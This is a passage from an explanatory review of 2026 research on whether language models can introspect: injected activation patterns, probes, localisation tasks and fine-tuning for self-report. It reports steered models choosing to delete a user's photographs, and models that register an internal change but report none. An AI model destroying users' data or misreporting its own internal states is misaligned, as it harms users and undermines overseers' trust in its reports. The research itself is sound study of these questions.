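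In the best-known test, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern of activity representing a concept to a model as it ran, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes did, and could sometimes name the concept. When the pattern represented text in capital letters, the model mentioned something intense and high-volume. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, notes that the production models never reported an added pattern in a hundred trials without one.

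*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out Lindsey's criteria for an introspective report. The report must be correct, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. The state must influence the report internally, which rules out a model that reads its own strange output and infers that something is wrong. The report must also come from a representation of the state, rather than from the state turning directly into words.

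Critics have found simpler explanations for some successes. Ely Hahami and colleagues showed that adding a pattern to Llama-3.1-8B can make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lederman and Mahowald found that open models detect a disturbance more readily than they identify it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) mentions the opposite failure, in which a model detects the disturbance internally but answers that there was none.

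One way to avoid the bias towards "yes" is to ask the model where the disturbance was, not whether there was one. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 models nine numbered sentences, altered the activations for one of them and asked which it was. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. The 32B model was right 89.6 per cent of the time when the activations were altered at the earliest layer, but only 37.7 per cent at layer 6.

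A simple probe could find the altered sentence much earlier in training than the model could. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model still performed at chance. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time. The alteration evidently leaves an easily detected trace, so a model could report it without having any general ability to inspect itself.

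Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested a more meaningful internal state. Earlier researchers had found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bad feelings. Ferrara added this direction to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while they did neutral tasks, then asked the models what, if anything, had changed. The direction also altered the models' answers, so the models could have guessed what had changed by reading their own words. To control for this, Ferrara showed them the same words again without the direction added.

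The models almost never named pain more often than their words alone would explain. Qwen2.5-32B didn't name it in any of 2,880 trials. Yet just before the model reported, a probe could tell the pain direction from the sadness direction 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The direction also affected choices. Choosing between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in at least 80 per cent of trials under the pain direction and at most 29 per cent under the sadness direction.

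"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. When Ferrara let the models complete the words "I feel:", they used words like "guilty" and "worthless" and never a word for physical pain, so a model that didn't tick "pain" might have been right. But a wrong name would not so easily explain why the models mostly failed to report any change at all.

These failures matter for a model's statements about its own condition, but much less for its statements about the world. A model can estimate a patient's chance of kidney disease by considering the patient, as Evans's man considers armies and alliances, and the estimate can predict the model's choices without any introspection. To report an added pattern, however, the model would have to detect something about its own processing that its text doesn't reveal.

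Training can improve such reports. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested six Llama-3.2 and Gemma-4 models and found that the ability to locate altered sentences appears at around 2 to 3 billion weights and can be taught. Ferrara trained small additions to the 7B and 8B models, and with these the models named the added state correctly on every new task. But when he tested models trained this way on states left out of training, they mostly reported nothing or used the label of a similar state they had learned.
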